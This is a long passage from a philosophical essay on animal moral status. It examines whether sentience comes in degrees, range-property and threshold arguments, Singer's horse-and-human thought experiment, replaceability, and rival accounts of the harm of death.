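Sher's observation is plausible, but it is hard to derive equal status from it. Floris and Timmer report in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) that Richard Arneson, an influential critic of theories of basic equality, objects that having a subjectivity also comes in degrees. Even if Sher is right that it doesn't, the genius and the dullard are equal in one respect and unequal in many others, and someone who thinks that intelligence raises status will ask why that one respect should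 be the one that counts.

Cochrane could answer that differences in intensity, at least, already count when we weigh interests. If the same injury hurts a gorilla five times as much as it hurts a goldfish, equal consideration of interests already gives the gorilla's pain five times the weight. If the gorilla also had five times the status because it can feel five times as intensely, its pain would count twenty-five times as much, and we would have counted the same difference twice. This seems a good reason not to let status vary with intensity, but it doesn't address the view that reasoning or self-awareness raises a being's status for some reason unrelated to how much the being can gain or lose.

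Fasel has not accepted that sentience is all-or-nothing. In *More Equal Than Others: A Response* (2025), he said that the question was unsettled, and that Cochrane could solve the problem by stipulating that the law should treat sentience as all-or-nothing whether or not it is. But Cochrane would then be doing much the same as Fasel, who also wants the law to ignore differences between individuals for the sake of equality. In *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach* (2026), Fasel repeats that sentience-based theories have not done enough to show that sentience is all-or-nothing.

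He is asking only which theory could win over people who fear that animal rights would water down human rights, and he calls Cochrane's theory one of the most attractive arguments for including animals, so he and Cochrane disagree less than it first appears. Stipulation may be a sensible way to write a statute, since legislators have to draw lines somewhere, but it can't show that the beings who benefit really are equals. Sutherland (2026), reviewing Fasel's book in *Legal Pragmatism for Animals*, makes a related complaint, asking why protections based on group membership should survive if social attitudes change.

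### Range properties

As a last defence, Cochrane concedes that sentience varies but still argues for equality, by treating sentience as a range property. The idea comes from John Rawls, who needed a basis for equality among people whose abilities differ. In the passage that Zuolo quotes, Rawls explains it with a circle. Whether a point is inside the circle depends on its distance from the centre, which varies, but all the points inside are equally inside. If the radius is one unit, a point 0.1 units from the centre is no more inside than a point 0.9 units away, while a point 1.1 units away is outside.

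Rawls applied this to the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form a conception of what is good in life. People have them to different degrees, but all who have enough of both are persons, and persons are owed equal justice. Zuolo adds the example of residence. Someone who lives a mile from the border is as much a resident of the country as someone who lives in the middle of it.

Range properties also appear in animal ethics. Tom Regan, a leading theorist of animal rights, held that every "subject-of-a-life" has equal moral worth. According to Zuolo, Regan counted all mammals over a year old as subjects of a life because they have perception, memory, expectations about the future and self-consciousness. Animals can have these capacities to very different degrees, but Regan did not treat the differences as affecting their worth.

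Zuolo adapts three standard objections to range properties from Tom Parr and Adam Slavny. The first is that any range excludes some beings. The second is that it seems arbitrary to put the boundary in one place rather than slightly to one side. The third is that it is unclear why differences inside the range shouldn't count.

Sentience meets the exclusion objection fairly well, though the other two objections are harder to meet. Regan's criterion leaves out most animals. He tries to include them as a precaution, which Zuolo finds dubious. Rawls's criterion threatens to leave out infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities. The only humans Cochrane's sentience criterion has to exclude are those who have permanently lost all consciousness. He points out that most people in comas recover, and that brain scans suggest some unresponsive patients are aware.

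### Why differences inside the range might count

Two points inside Rawls's circle are equally inside it, even if one is closer to the centre. Both descriptions are true, so a theorist who uses the first and ignores the second needs a reason. The political philosopher Ian Carter, whom Zuolo quotes, explains that principles of equality depend on a conditional rule: if individuals are equal in a certain sense, we should treat them equally in a certain sense. Part of the support for this rule comes from Aristotle's principle that equals deserve equal treatment and unequals unequal treatment. But Aristotle's principle applies just as well to the second description. It supports treating the two points alike because both are inside the circle, and differently because one is nearer the centre. To choose between these, we need a further judgement about which fact is morally relevant.

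Arneson argues that if the proposed basis for equality comes in degrees, differences above the threshold will produce differences in moral standing or status. If the basis is all-or-nothing, he thinks it will be too insubstantial to justify equality. He imagines a creature with very little brain power that sets itself only three goals in its life, one per decade, and each is to have lunch now. If any capacity to set goals were enough for equal status, this creature would have the same status as an adult human.

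On Cochrane's view, a creature that felt one faint twinge every ten years and nothing else would have the same status as a gorilla. This may sound absurd only because people take "same status" to mean "same importance". The creature has hardly any interests, so giving them equal consideration would require almost nothing of others. The implication is harder to accept if equal status brings an equal right to life, since protecting a life can require a lot.

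Cochrane can let the strength of the right depend on the strength of the interest. But then, as Fasel points out, if an animal with great mental complexity and a human with less were competing for their lives, the animal would win. Many defenders of human rights will dislike this consequence. Equal status doesn't guarantee that humans have equally strong rights when their interests differ.

In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), Carter gives a reason for ignoring differences in ability among persons. Roughly, he thinks that once we know people have enough ability to count as persons, we respect them partly by not assessing their abilities any further. An official who measured each citizen's reasoning ability before deciding how much concern to show them would insult the cleverest as well as the least clever. This explains why it matters whether someone reaches the threshold, but not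 how far above it they are. However, the argument seems to depend on the special kind of respect due to someone who can take responsibility for their own life. A pig suffers no indignity when a scientist tests its memory, so an egalitarian who wants to include pigs will need a different reason.

In *Problems with Sentientist Politics*, Valadez argues that Cochrane's own reasoning counts against him. Cochrane had objected to basing moral worth on moral agency, because humans have moral agency to different degrees and it is unclear why their worth shouldn't differ too. Valadez asks why the same objection doesn't apply to sentience. Cochrane describes sentient animals as having a perspective on the world, an experience of themselves, and feelings such as pain and joy. Valadez thinks animals vary hugely in all three.

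Valadez divides the experience of oneself into three categories taken from David DeGrazia. Bodily self-awareness is awareness of one's own body and how it differs from its surroundings, which probably every sentient animal has. Social self-awareness is awareness of one's place in a group, and introspective self-awareness is awareness of one's own mental states. Valadez describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a bottlenose dolphin called Natua for telling high-pitched sounds from low ones. They gradually brought the sounds closer in pitch, then gave him a button that let him skip a trial. Natua answered the easy trials quickly, but wavered over the hard ones and used the button. Valadez takes this to mean that he was monitoring his own uncertainty. In another study, chimpanzees had to walk elsewhere to collect their food, and they were more likely to set off after a correct answer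 even though nobody had told them whether they were right.

These results suggest that some animals can keep track of what they know. This may not make them more sentient, since a dolphin that couldn't judge its own uncertainty might feel just as much pain. Valadez also mentions evidence of similar abilities in rats and honeybees, so the trait doesn't divide animals into the expected ranks. But he is still right that if "experiencing oneself" is part of what gives animals their worth, Cochrane needs to explain why having much more of it makes no difference.

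Valadez concludes that there are levels of moral status, but he bases them on vulnerability and need and doesn't claim that some sentient beings have greater worth than others. A unitarian could accept most of this, because an animal that suffers more from isolation has a larger interest in company. Different interests can also lead to different rights. In Fasel's example, a society might give a right to family life to chickens, which are social, but not to tigers, which are solitary and meet only to breed. The tigers would have fewer rights, but they wouldn't rank lower in any hierarchy, because they would lack nothing they had an interest in.

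### Whether sentience avoids the problem

Zuolo argues that sentience has the same problems as Rawls's idea of personhood, and that Cochrane has only moved them to another level. Having interests depends on things that vary, such as the capacities to feel pain and to remember and the kind of nervous system a creature has, even though it may look like a yes-or-no property. So a creature has interests only if it has enough of some underlying capacity or combination of capacities, and one can again ask why that amount is enough and why having more makes no difference. Zuolo gives the example of a shrimp, whose feelings, if it has any, are probably fewer and simpler than a mammal's. He thinks we can safely say that it is less sentient.

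Zuolo seems right about differences inside the range. His argument about the position of the threshold is weaker, because some thresholds are real even though the quantity underneath them varies smoothly. Water gets colder by degrees, but it freezes at a particular temperature that nobody chose. The threshold for sentience might be like that if a nervous system starts to produce feeling when it reaches a certain kind of organisation. The philosopher Rainer Ebert, whom Zuolo also criticises, thinks the line between conscious and non-conscious life is "anything but arbitrary". Zuolo shows that the basis of sentience comes in degrees, but that alone doesn't show that Ebert is wrong.

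Cochrane makes the more modest claim that a threshold for sentience would be easier to set than one for personhood. Personhood includes several capacities, such as empathy, moral reasoning and an understanding of oneself over time, and a theorist has to choose which to require and how much of each. Sentience is a single capacity. But when Cochrane suggests how to set its threshold, he mentions interests of some specified type, intensity or duration. A theorist would then have to choose which of the three to use and how much of each to require, so the task may not be much simpler.

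Singer avoids range properties by giving up equal status as a starting point and attaching equality to interests. Zuolo thinks this leaves very little equality. If an "interestometer" could measure the weight of any interest, two interests with the same reading should count equally, but only because their weights happened to match, which would not show that their owners are equals. Without such a device, we may be treating two interests as equal only because we can't tell which is larger. Zuolo asks whether his interest in food is on a par with a snake's. He suspects that nobody can weigh an interest without knowing how it fits into the rest of its owner's life.

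Singer could accept much of this, since his principle only forbids giving the snake's hunger less weight because it is a snake's. Zuolo grants that the principle forbids this but regards it as a minimal form of equality. Although the principle is minimal in theory, much of what people do to animals in practice would be wrong under it.

### Equal persons and superior persons

Floris and Timmer give the most detailed treatment of where to put the threshold. They argue that nothing can justify making a being's status depend on a very slight difference in some capacity.

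Many philosophers reply that the threshold is only vague, like the age at which people become mature enough to vote. Three is clearly too young and thirty is clearly old enough. Floris and Timmer answer that a vague zone must have edges, and that it is arbitrary to put one being just inside the zone and a nearly identical being just outside. But the edges may themselves be vague. Their more persuasive answer is that vagueness is a bigger problem when more is at stake. Telling a child to come in when it gets dark does no harm, though nobody can say exactly when that is. But a great deal depends on whether a being has full moral status, and it is hard to justify a huge difference in treatment by pointing to a line that could as easily have been drawn somewhere else.

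They also consider the comparison with freezing. Physics explains why water freezes at a certain temperature, and the rules of an exam explain why a certain mark is a pass, but no law of nature explains why a certain amount of reasoning ability should bring a higher moral status. Social convention could set a threshold, but conventions could also support prejudice against disabled people or other species.

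Floris and Timmer conclude that moral theories can't avoid arbitrary thresholds and should therefore give them less importance. On their "moderate discontinuity view", beings just above a threshold may have only a moderately higher status than beings just below it. Any large difference in status has to come mainly from how far apart the beings are in capacity. The table shows why this is a problem for the common belief that all persons are equal and rank far above other animals. The capacity scores for the dolphin, the child and the adult follow an example of theirs, in which the threshold for personhood is 5. The remaining numbers are illustrative.

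| Being | Capacity | Status if persons are equal and far above all animals | Status if persons are equal | Status if adults are far above dolphins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dolphin | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Three-year-old child | 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Adult | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

In the first status column, the child has only slightly more capacity than the dolphin but two and a half times its status. If the threshold could as easily have been 4 or 7, nothing justifies such a jump. The next column reduces the jump while keeping persons equal, so an adult's interests count only one and a half times as much as a dolphin's. The last column restores the adult's large lead over the dolphin, but it also ranks the adult well above the child. Since few people would give up equality among persons, Floris and Timmer think we should give up the claim that persons are far superior to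 animals. They suggest that minor human benefits, such as entertainment or a modest medical improvement, can't justify harming dolphins or apes.

This is a strong argument against anyone who bases both beliefs on a single capacity that varies, but it rules out only a large gap between persons and the animals closest to them. It allows a large gap between persons and simpler animals. In the column where persons are equal, they still have six times the status of a mouse. The argument also depends on a child and a dolphin being close together on one scale, which someone could dispute by basing human equality on something other than individual capacities. Attempts to do that have their own difficulties, as the replies to Singer about infants showed.

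The argument also threatens unitarians, who give every sentient being the same full status, so that status jumps from nothing to the maximum where sentience begins. Floris and Timmer say that this lowest threshold is as arbitrary as the higher ones and should also mark only a moderate change in status. If they are right about sentience, a barely sentient creature should have only slightly more status than one that feels nothing. A unitarian can avoid this conclusion if sentience begins at a real boundary, as ice does at the freezing point of water. Floris and Timmer admit that such a view may be plausible for something as basic as consciousness, though they think it has little prospect for autonomy or rational agency. They would also want an explanation of why feeling starts where it does, which nobody has yet. Egalitarians can therefore allow that sentience comes in degrees, but it is much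 harder for them to do without a definite point where it starts.

### A low status for plants

People who think that sentience and status both come in degrees can also use this reasoning to grant some status to more beings. In *Better to be a Pig Dissatisfied than a Plant Satisfied* (2024), Terrill and Veit suggest that plants might be "quasi-sentient" and have partial moral status. They were responding to a debate that began when Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo argued that scientists should take plant sentience seriously. Terrill and Veit suspect that many critics dismissed the idea because they assumed that plants would then matter as much as animals. If status comes in degrees, plants could matter a little but still much less than pigs.

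Terrill and Veit argue that if plants have some rudimentary capacity for subjective experience, and if that capacity gives beings moral status, then plants may have some status and people may have some reason to consider their interests. The evidence they review is behavioural. Venus flytraps may count touches on their trigger hairs before they close, for example, and tomato plants give off airborne sounds when cut or short of water. But plants have no known central system for integrating information, and critics doubt that any of this behaviour requires experience. In a 2020 survey that Terrill and Veit cite, about 7 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that some plants are conscious.

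Terrill and Veit are right that rejecting equality between plants and pigs is not in itself a reason to deny plants any status. But that conclusion may not require their gradualism. A unitarian can say that a lettuce's interests, if it has any, count as much as the equal interests of any other being, but are almost certainly tiny. Eating a lettuce would then do far less harm than killing a pig, even if the two had the same status. The unitarian would have more trouble with rights than with weighing interests, because an equal right to life for lettuces would be hard to respect in practice.

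The experiences Terrill and Veit have in mind are also not enough to support the status they propose. They use "sentience" in the broad sense, so a plant could be sentient even if nothing ever felt good or bad to it. They would need to show that plants might have good or bad experiences, however faint, before degrees of consciousness could give plants interests of any size.

Gradualism has the same problem at the upper end as the sliding scale that levels off at persons. Terrill and Veit would have to explain why differences in sentience matter between a plant and a pig but not between one person and another.

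## Singer's comparison of lives through preferences

A unitarian who gives a mouse and a human the same moral status still has to say which one a rescuer should save from drowning. Singer's theory favours the human, and he thinks it can do so without discounting anything the mouse feels, because he treats death differently from pain. He developed this view over several editions of *Practical Ethics*, and the third edition (2011) contains the fullest version.

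Singer holds that equal pains count equally, and that self-awareness matters here only if it adds to the suffering, as dread does. He says it would be ludicrous to insist that a self-aware human suffers more from going without veal than a calf suffers from being unable to walk, stretch or eat grass. He asks why a self-aware being's smaller interests should ever come before a merely sentient being's larger ones when the self-aware being's life and faculties aren't at stake.

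When a life is at stake, self-awareness does matter, because it affects what the victim wants. Singer was then a preference utilitarian, meaning he thought the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects. Most people want to go on living, and they want many other things they can have only if they do. Killing them thwarts all of these preferences.

A being that Singer calls "merely conscious" can feel pleasure and pain but has no conception of itself as existing over time. It may want a pain to stop or a pleasant experience to continue, but it has no preferences about its long-term future, and its desires don't survive sleep. Suppose a vet anaesthetises two such animals, and one wakes an hour later while the other dies without waking. Neither animal had any wish about what would happen after the injection, so the death thwarted no more preferences than the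 sleep did. Singer says that, from the point of view of the animal that wakes, it is as if a new being with new preferences had come into existence. A human patient's wish to finish her degree, by contrast, doesn't lapse when she loses consciousness.

It is hard to say which animals are merely conscious. Singer describes Tatu, a chimpanzee who had learned sign language and whose keepers put up a Christmas tree with edible ornaments every year after Thanksgiving. One year it began to snow before the tree was up, and Tatu signed "Candy tree?" Her keepers took this to mean that she remembered the tree and knew it was due. Even chickens look ahead a little. *Peter Singer's Animal Ethics* (Allegri, 2025) cites a study in which chickens learned to wait 22 seconds before pecking a button to get more food. This shows some self-control, but the chickens may still have no wish to be alive next month.

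Singer thinks killing a merely conscious animal can make the world worse, even if the animal dies in its sleep. His comparison with an anaesthetic is only about whether preferences are thwarted. He also holds that pleasure is valuable whether or not anyone has a preference for it, and a dead animal will have no more pleasure. He calls his case for the value of such lives "somewhat shaky", partly because people disagree about whether pleasure that nobody ever has is a loss to anyone.

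### The horse and the human

Some people object to any ranking of lives. They accept that a person can study philosophy and a mouse can't, but say that a mouse's pleasures are all it has, and matter as much to it as philosophy does to the keenest philosopher. Singer replies that we could compare the two lives if we could find an impartial standpoint, and he describes one in a thought experiment.

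Singer imagines that he can turn himself into a horse. As a horse, he has exactly the mental experiences of a horse, and as a human, exactly those of a human. He can also enter a third state, in which he remembers exactly what it was like to be each. In this state, he chooses whether to live another life as a horse or as a human, where each life would be about as good as lives of its kind can reasonably be expected to be. Singer says that he would in effect be choosing between the value of a horse's life to the horse and the value of a human's life to the human.

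Singer grants that this choice is hard to imagine, and that one might doubt whether the idea of a being that is neither horse nor human but remembers being both is coherent. But he thinks he can make some sense of the choice, and is fairly confident that the chooser would prefer some forms of life to others. In general, he expects people to prefer lives with more self-awareness, more rationality and a broader range of possible experiences. He says other comparisons may be too difficult, and we might not have the slightest idea whether it would be better to be a fish or a snake.

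The thought experiment resembles a test that John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) to show that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. Mill said that to compare two pleasures, we should ask people who have experienced both, whom philosophers call Mill's competent judges. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, and not out of moral obligation, it is the more desirable pleasure. Mill thought that few humans would agree to become an animal, even if promised every pleasure the animal can enjoy. He concluded that it is better to be "a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied", and better to be a dissatisfied Socrates than a satisfied fool. If the pig or the fool disagrees, Mill argued, it is because they know only their own side of the question.

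Critics have asked whether Socrates knows both sides, since he has never been a fool and may be unable to enjoy idle pleasures without wanting to understand or improve something. Singer shares this doubt and answers it by stipulating that the chooser in his third state has lived both lives and remembers them perfectly. He also points out that Mill's argument for preferring a human's life to a pig's is exactly parallel to his argument for preferring an intelligent person's life to a fool's, which readers often miss. By "fool" Mill probably meant someone with an intellectual disability. Singer thinks it would be hard to accept the first preference and reject the second.

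### Testing the choice

The chooser isn't neutral, even with a perfect memory of both lives. Singer says that the third state might be closer to a human existence in its self-awareness and rationality. It would have to be, because a horse can't compare two whole lives and choose between them. So anyone able to choose already has some of the capacities whose value is in question. A chooser who makes plans may look back on life as a horse and miss having plans, though the horse didn't miss them. Most adults would probably refuse to spend another lifetime as a happy four-year-old, but this doesn't show that four-year-olds get less out of their days than adults do.

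Singer could reply that people who have a capacity need not favour lives that contain it. A trained wine taster can still prefer cheap wine, and many people with demanding jobs say they envy their cats. He could also tell the chooser to ignore what now seems to be missing and consider only how each life felt at the time. This would reduce the bias, but the chooser would then be comparing amounts of enjoyment. If the horse enjoyed its days more, the chooser would have to pick the horse's life, and self-awareness would matter only as a source of further pleasures and pains.

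Different people might also choose differently. Singer imagines only himself in the third state, but suppose ten people enter it, and seven choose to be human again while three choose to be horses. Mill's rule of following the majority when competent judges disagree would rank the human life higher. But it is hard to say what the other three got wrong, because they remember both lives as accurately as the seven do. Perhaps nobody is wrong, and the human life is better for some choosers and the horse's life for others, in which case there is no single ranking of the two lives. If the three are mistaken, something other than preference must make one life better than the other, and Singer would need to say what it is.

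The most serious difficulty is that the chooser's preference belongs to neither of the beings whose lives are being compared. The horse has no preference between being a horse and being a human, because it has never considered the matter. Singer first describes the choice as one between each life's value to the being living it. Two paragraphs later he says that the comparison is "more objective – or at least intersubjective" and goes beyond each being's own point of view. These aren't the same, since people can prefer a life for reasons that have little to do with how good it would be for them. Someone might choose another human life out of curiosity or pride, or because a human can cure diseases and a horse can't. Mill tried to exclude moral motives from his test, but pride and curiosity are harder to exclude. The chooser may also just want more time, since humans usually live far longer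 than horses, and Singer doesn't say whether the two lives would be equally long.

The thought experiment does at least weaken one argument for the equal value of all lives, which is that nobody can compare them because each life is everything to the one who lives it. Singer says that if the choice makes sense at all, then we can make sense of one life having more value than another, whichever way the choice would go. But comparable lives could still turn out to be equally valuable, so he also needs his claim about what people would choose, which is only a guess.

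Even if his guess is correct, the ranking doesn't depend on how sentient anyone is. Suppose the chooser could also come back as a second kind of horse, whose pleasures and pains were twice as strong as an ordinary horse's but whose mind was otherwise the same. If the choice followed the amount of feeling in a life, the chooser would have to prefer this horse to the ordinary one. But a cautious chooser might well prefer the ordinary horse, because the other's pains would be twice as bad. And a human life could be the most attractive of the three without containing the strongest feelings, because its appeal is that the person has plans and understands what is happening.

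Singer comes closest to sentience when he refers to the "range of possible experiences", but having more kinds of experience is different from being more able to feel. One can therefore accept his whole ranking and still believe, as Francione does, that sentience is all-or-nothing. The horse and the human would both be sentient, and the human would also have other things to lose. The ranking doesn't support unequal status either, since it concerns only what each life contains.

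### Richness and lost opportunities

R. G. Frey, an American philosopher who defended some experiments on animals, ranked lives in a similar order without an imaginary chooser. In *Moral Standing, The Value of Lives, and Speciesism*, Frey (1988) accepts that animals have moral standing, because they have experiences and their lives can go well or badly. But he thinks that lives differ in value, because a life's value depends on its quality, its quality on its richness, and its richness on the being's capacities for enrichment. A dog can enjoy food, play and company, while a typical human can enjoy these and also make music, fall in love, pursue a career and decide what kind of person to be.

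Frey accepted the consequence that made Singer's readers uncomfortable. On his criteria, some humans are so severely and permanently impaired that their lives are less rich than those of many healthy animals. When an experiment's benefits were large enough to justify using an animal, and a human with a less valuable life would serve equally well, Frey could find no principle that always required researchers to use the animal. He disliked this conclusion and could have avoided it by opposing the experiments altogether, but he thought their benefits were too great to give up. He allowed that public outrage and the distress of relatives could be strong reasons against using humans, but these side effects don't show that the human's life is worth more.

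Frey was more consistent than people who use capacities to rank humans above animals but not to rank humans against each other. But his measure of richness raises the same problem of choosing weights as profiles of consciousness do. A list of enriching activities that includes music and careers but leaves out following a scent through a wood will favour humans from the start. Outsiders also often underestimate how good disabled people's lives are for them, which is a reason for caution about judging richness from a list of abilities.

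Tom Regan rejected utilitarianism and held that every subject-of-a-life has equal inherent value, yet he also thought that death usually harms a human more than a dog. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he imagines four normal adult humans and a dog, all about the same size, in a lifeboat that can hold only four of them. If nobody goes overboard, everyone will drown. Regan says the dog should go overboard. He thinks death harms a being by foreclosing opportunities for satisfaction, and that it forecloses more of them, and a greater variety, for any of the humans than for the dog.

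Regan says the answer would be the same if the survivors had to throw a million dogs overboard to save the four humans. He compares the harm to each individual separately and doesn't add up the harms to the dogs, so no number of smaller harms can outweigh the larger one. Many people who agree about a single dog find this hard to accept. His view still shows that one death can be a greater harm than another even when both individuals have equal status, because he gives the dog and the humans the same inherent value. His argument requires only that the dog has fewer good things ahead of it than the humans do, whether or not it anticipates them or prefers to stay alive.

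Regan didn't think the lifeboat case justified animal experiments. Everyone in the boat is already in danger, while a laboratory puts healthy animals in danger to benefit others. But in such emergencies, his principle also applies to humans. If one of the four people had permanently lost the capacity for nearly all satisfactions, death would deprive that person of less than it would the dog, and Regan's reasoning would favour the dog. It is also unclear why variety should matter so much. A dog that loves the same walk every morning loses a thousand pleasures if it dies three years early, and it may enjoy the thousandth walk as much as the first.

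### The interest in continued life

Singer and Regan disagree about whether a being must want a future in order to lose something by missing it. Singer takes the preference view that it must, at least where the victim's own interests are concerned. In *Taking Life* (Singer, 2011), a book chapter on killing animals, he writes that sentience is enough to entitle a being to equal consideration of its interests, but doesn't give it "a personal interest in continuing to live".

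Francione disagrees. In *Introduction to Animal Rights* (2000), he argues that sentience evolved as a means of survival rather than as an end in itself. Pain helps animals notice threats, and he thinks it would be very odd if sentient beings had no interest in surviving. He also describes people with a form of amnesia who are aware of themselves in the present but have no sense of their past or future, and nobody would say that they lose nothing by dying.

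The argument from evolution is weak, since a trait can serve a purpose that its owner has no interest in. A plant's roots grow towards water because this helped its ancestors survive, but that doesn't give the plant an interest in living. The amnesia example is better, because someone who can't think about next week can still enjoy it when it comes. Singer might answer that the amnesia is usually temporary and that the patient's old preferences still count, but the example seems just as persuasive if the condition is permanent.

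Sherry Colb, a law professor at Cornell, also held that sentience is enough for an interest in staying alive. In *Beating Hearts* (2016), which she wrote with Michael Dorf, she argued that sentient animals have a claim not to be killed as well as not to suffer. On this view, death can harm an animal that doesn't understand it, because a being that can have good experiences has an interest in having more of them.

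Carruthers, who has little sympathy with animal rights, gives one of the clearest defences of this idea. In *Utilitarianism and the Harm of Killing*, he imagines that an uncle he has never heard of leaves him millions, and that a crooked lawyer steals the money before he learns about it. He never misses the money, but the theft harms him by preventing satisfactions he would otherwise have had. Death harms both people and animals in this way. He also points out a peculiar consequence of counting only the preferences a being has at the moment. If you have nothing better to do, you ought to feed a hungry dog, because it wants food. Once the dog has eaten and is lying contentedly, you could kill it painlessly without thwarting any of its desires.

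A commenter on Singer's chapter argues that animals have preferences about the future even if they never think about being alive. A cow that sets off across a field wants to reach the greener grass. If she dies painlessly on the way, she doesn't get what she wanted, and she could only have got it by staying alive. So any desire that takes time to satisfy creates an interest in living that long. Singer's theory can accommodate this, but it gives the cow an interest in living only a few more minutes, and none while she is asleep.

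Jeff McMahan (2025), in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, holds that the strength of a being's present interest in some future good depends on how good it would be and on how strong the psychological connections are, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, between the being now and the being that would enjoy it. Suppose a woman's future would contain 100 units of good, and we multiply this by 0.9 because she is closely connected to her future self. Her interest in living would then be 90. A horse with a future worth 40 and weaker connections, say 0.3, would have an interest of 12. A newborn baby with a future worth 100 but very slight connections to it, say 0.05, would have a present interest of only 5.

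McMahan uses a case from Bernard Williams to support the idea that even bare continuity of consciousness matters. In the case, someone will destroy all your memories, beliefs, desires and character traits over the next hour, while your brain stays conscious, and will then torture your body. It still seems rational to fear the torture. If so, a merely conscious being has some personal stake in its future, even though it can't think about that future.

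On this account, sentience is enough for some interest in living, as Francione and Colb say, while a more connected mind with more to look forward to has a stronger interest, as Singer and Regan say. But the numbers show that this ranking has an uncomfortable result for human infants. There is also no obvious reason to multiply by psychological connection, and neither Regan nor Carruthers does. Many people would say that a baby who dies loses in full the adult life it would have enjoyed.

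Ranking deaths by how bad they are also doesn't settle which killings are more wrong. In *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, McMahan assumes that when killing is wrong, how wrong it is usually depends on how bad the death is for the victim. That assumption makes it natural to think killing a horse is less wrong than killing a woman. But a twenty-year-old also loses more by dying than an eighty-year-old does, and hardly anyone thinks murdering the older person is less wrong. Carruthers treats the two questions separately, because he thinks killing people may also be wrong for interfering with their right to pursue their own projects.

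### Replaceable animals and irreplaceable persons

On Singer's preference view, if the only objection to painlessly killing a merely conscious animal is that the world loses some pleasure, a farmer can make up for the loss by breeding another animal that will enjoy life at least as much. Singer calls such animals "replaceable". He says self-aware beings are not, because a new being can't satisfy the dead one's wish to live. He doesn't think replaceability excuses factory farming, where he believes most animals' lives are too miserable to be a benefit to them. He also says that if animals are replaceable, so are humans at a similar mental level. He imagines clones whose minds never develop beyond infancy, living happily until surgeons painlessly kill them for their organs. He argues that anyone who defends eating meat on the grounds that animals are replaceable should be willing to defend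 this too.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that persons would be replaceable as well. He asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, the preferences of newly created people can't outweigh it too. Singer replied that creating a preference in order to satisfy it achieves nothing. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. He compared an unsatisfied preference to a debit in a ledger, and said that satisfying it merely cancels the debit. But everyone dies with some desires unsatisfied, so on this "debit view" every birth would add a net debit, and it would have been better if nobody had been born. Singer avoids this conclusion by appealing again to values that don't depend on preferences, such as happiness, love and knowledge, which can make it good that people exist.

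McMahan argues that this escape brings Hart's problem back. Suppose a woman's desire to live counts for 1,000 and the happiness in a new person's life counts for 100. Killing her to create eleven happy people would then produce a net gain of 100. Singer could prevent this by saying no amount of happiness can outweigh someone's desire to live. But if preferences always take priority, the happiness in a new life can't make up for the desires that will go unsatisfied in it, and having children is wrong again. McMahan concludes that a utilitarian can't reliably protect persons from replacement, and he thinks we need a separate moral constraint against killing.

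This is also where Singer's use of self-consciousness comes closest to a hierarchy of status. Zuolo argues that Singer can't work out how much a being's interests weigh without referring to its moral status, even though equal consideration was supposed to make status unnecessary. When self-awareness merely gives a being more preferences, Singer can easily answer that a person has an interest a fish lacks, and that if the fish had an equal interest, it would count equally. Replaceability is harder to explain this way. The fish's future pleasure counts but isn't owed to that fish, since the same pleasure in another fish would do as well, whereas the person's future matters for that person's own sake. This looks like a difference in how the two beings count, not just in how much each has to lose.

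Singer can reply that the difference depends on the preference, not on the kind of being that has it. A chimpanzee that wanted to go on living would be irreplaceable, while a human who had never been able to want this would be replaceable. This answers the charge of favouring a species, but it still sets a threshold on an ability that varies by degree, from looking ahead a few seconds to looking ahead several decades. It is hard to believe that a slight improvement in foresight makes a replaceable animal irreplaceable. Floris and Timmer's objection to large jumps in status seems to apply here too, whatever Singer calls the jump.

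### Singer without preferences

Singer has since abandoned preference utilitarianism. In 2014, he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek published *The Point of View of the Universe*, which favours hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek 2016) defends this view against several critics.

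The change removes the original reason for comparing a merely conscious animal's death with an anaesthetic. For a hedonist, it doesn't matter that the sleeping animal had no wishes about tomorrow. If it would have woken to a pleasant life, its death prevents that pleasure, just as a person's death does. A person's plans still matter indirectly, because people enjoy carrying them out and the fear of being killed would make everyone miserable. But thwarting a plan isn't bad if it causes no distress or loss of pleasure.

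Under hedonism, whether beings are replaceable depends on whether it is good to create additional happy beings. If it is, a sufficiently happy newcomer could in principle replace a person as well as a fish. If only beings who exist anyway count, neither is replaceable. McMahan points out that preference utilitarians face the same choice, so he thinks Singer's conversion to hedonism makes no difference to what Singer can consistently say about replacing persons. But it does remove Singer's reason for treating persons and merely conscious animals differently on this point.

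It also means that a preference for the human life over the horse's is only evidence about which life contains the greater balance of pleasure over pain, and it could be bad evidence. A chooser who remembered being happier as a horse, but wanted to be human again for the sake of philosophy, would be choosing the worse life by hedonist standards. Singer had already raised this difficulty for Mill in *Practical Ethics*. He wrote that it just doesn't seem true that a more intelligent being must have a greater capacity for happiness. Even if it does, Mill admits that Socrates fills his capacity less often than the fool does.

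Singer imagined a universe whose only sentient inhabitants are sheep, which graze on plentiful grass and die quickly without suffering. A hedonist has to prefer it to a universe of poets and scientists if the sheep have the greater surplus of pleasure over pain. On this view, self-awareness and planning make a life more valuable only if they make it more enjoyable. A human with forty good years left usually still has more to lose than a mouse with one, if only because forty years is longer. But a hedonist who would rather save the human than a young tortoise with a century of contented grazing ahead of it needs evidence about how much each enjoys a day.

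## Brophy's objection that no scale joins separate subjects

Evidence about how much a tortoise enjoys its day would help the hedonist only if a tortoise's enjoyment and a person's can be measured on the same scale. The novelist and animal-rights campaigner Brigid Brophy gives a reason to think they can't in *Animal Happiness*, her 1980 review of the first edition of *Practical Ethics* for the London Review of Books. Only the opening of the review is free to read, and the argument comes at the end of it.

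Brophy starts from two of Singer's puzzles. In the first, someone with two doses of painkiller finds two people hurt in an earthquake, and must choose between giving them one dose each and giving both doses to the one in worse pain. In the second, someone has enough medicine for one wound, and can save either X's leg or a toe belonging to Y, who has already lost a leg. Singer would settle such cases by weighing the interests of everyone affected, but Brophy thinks this weighing has no real function.

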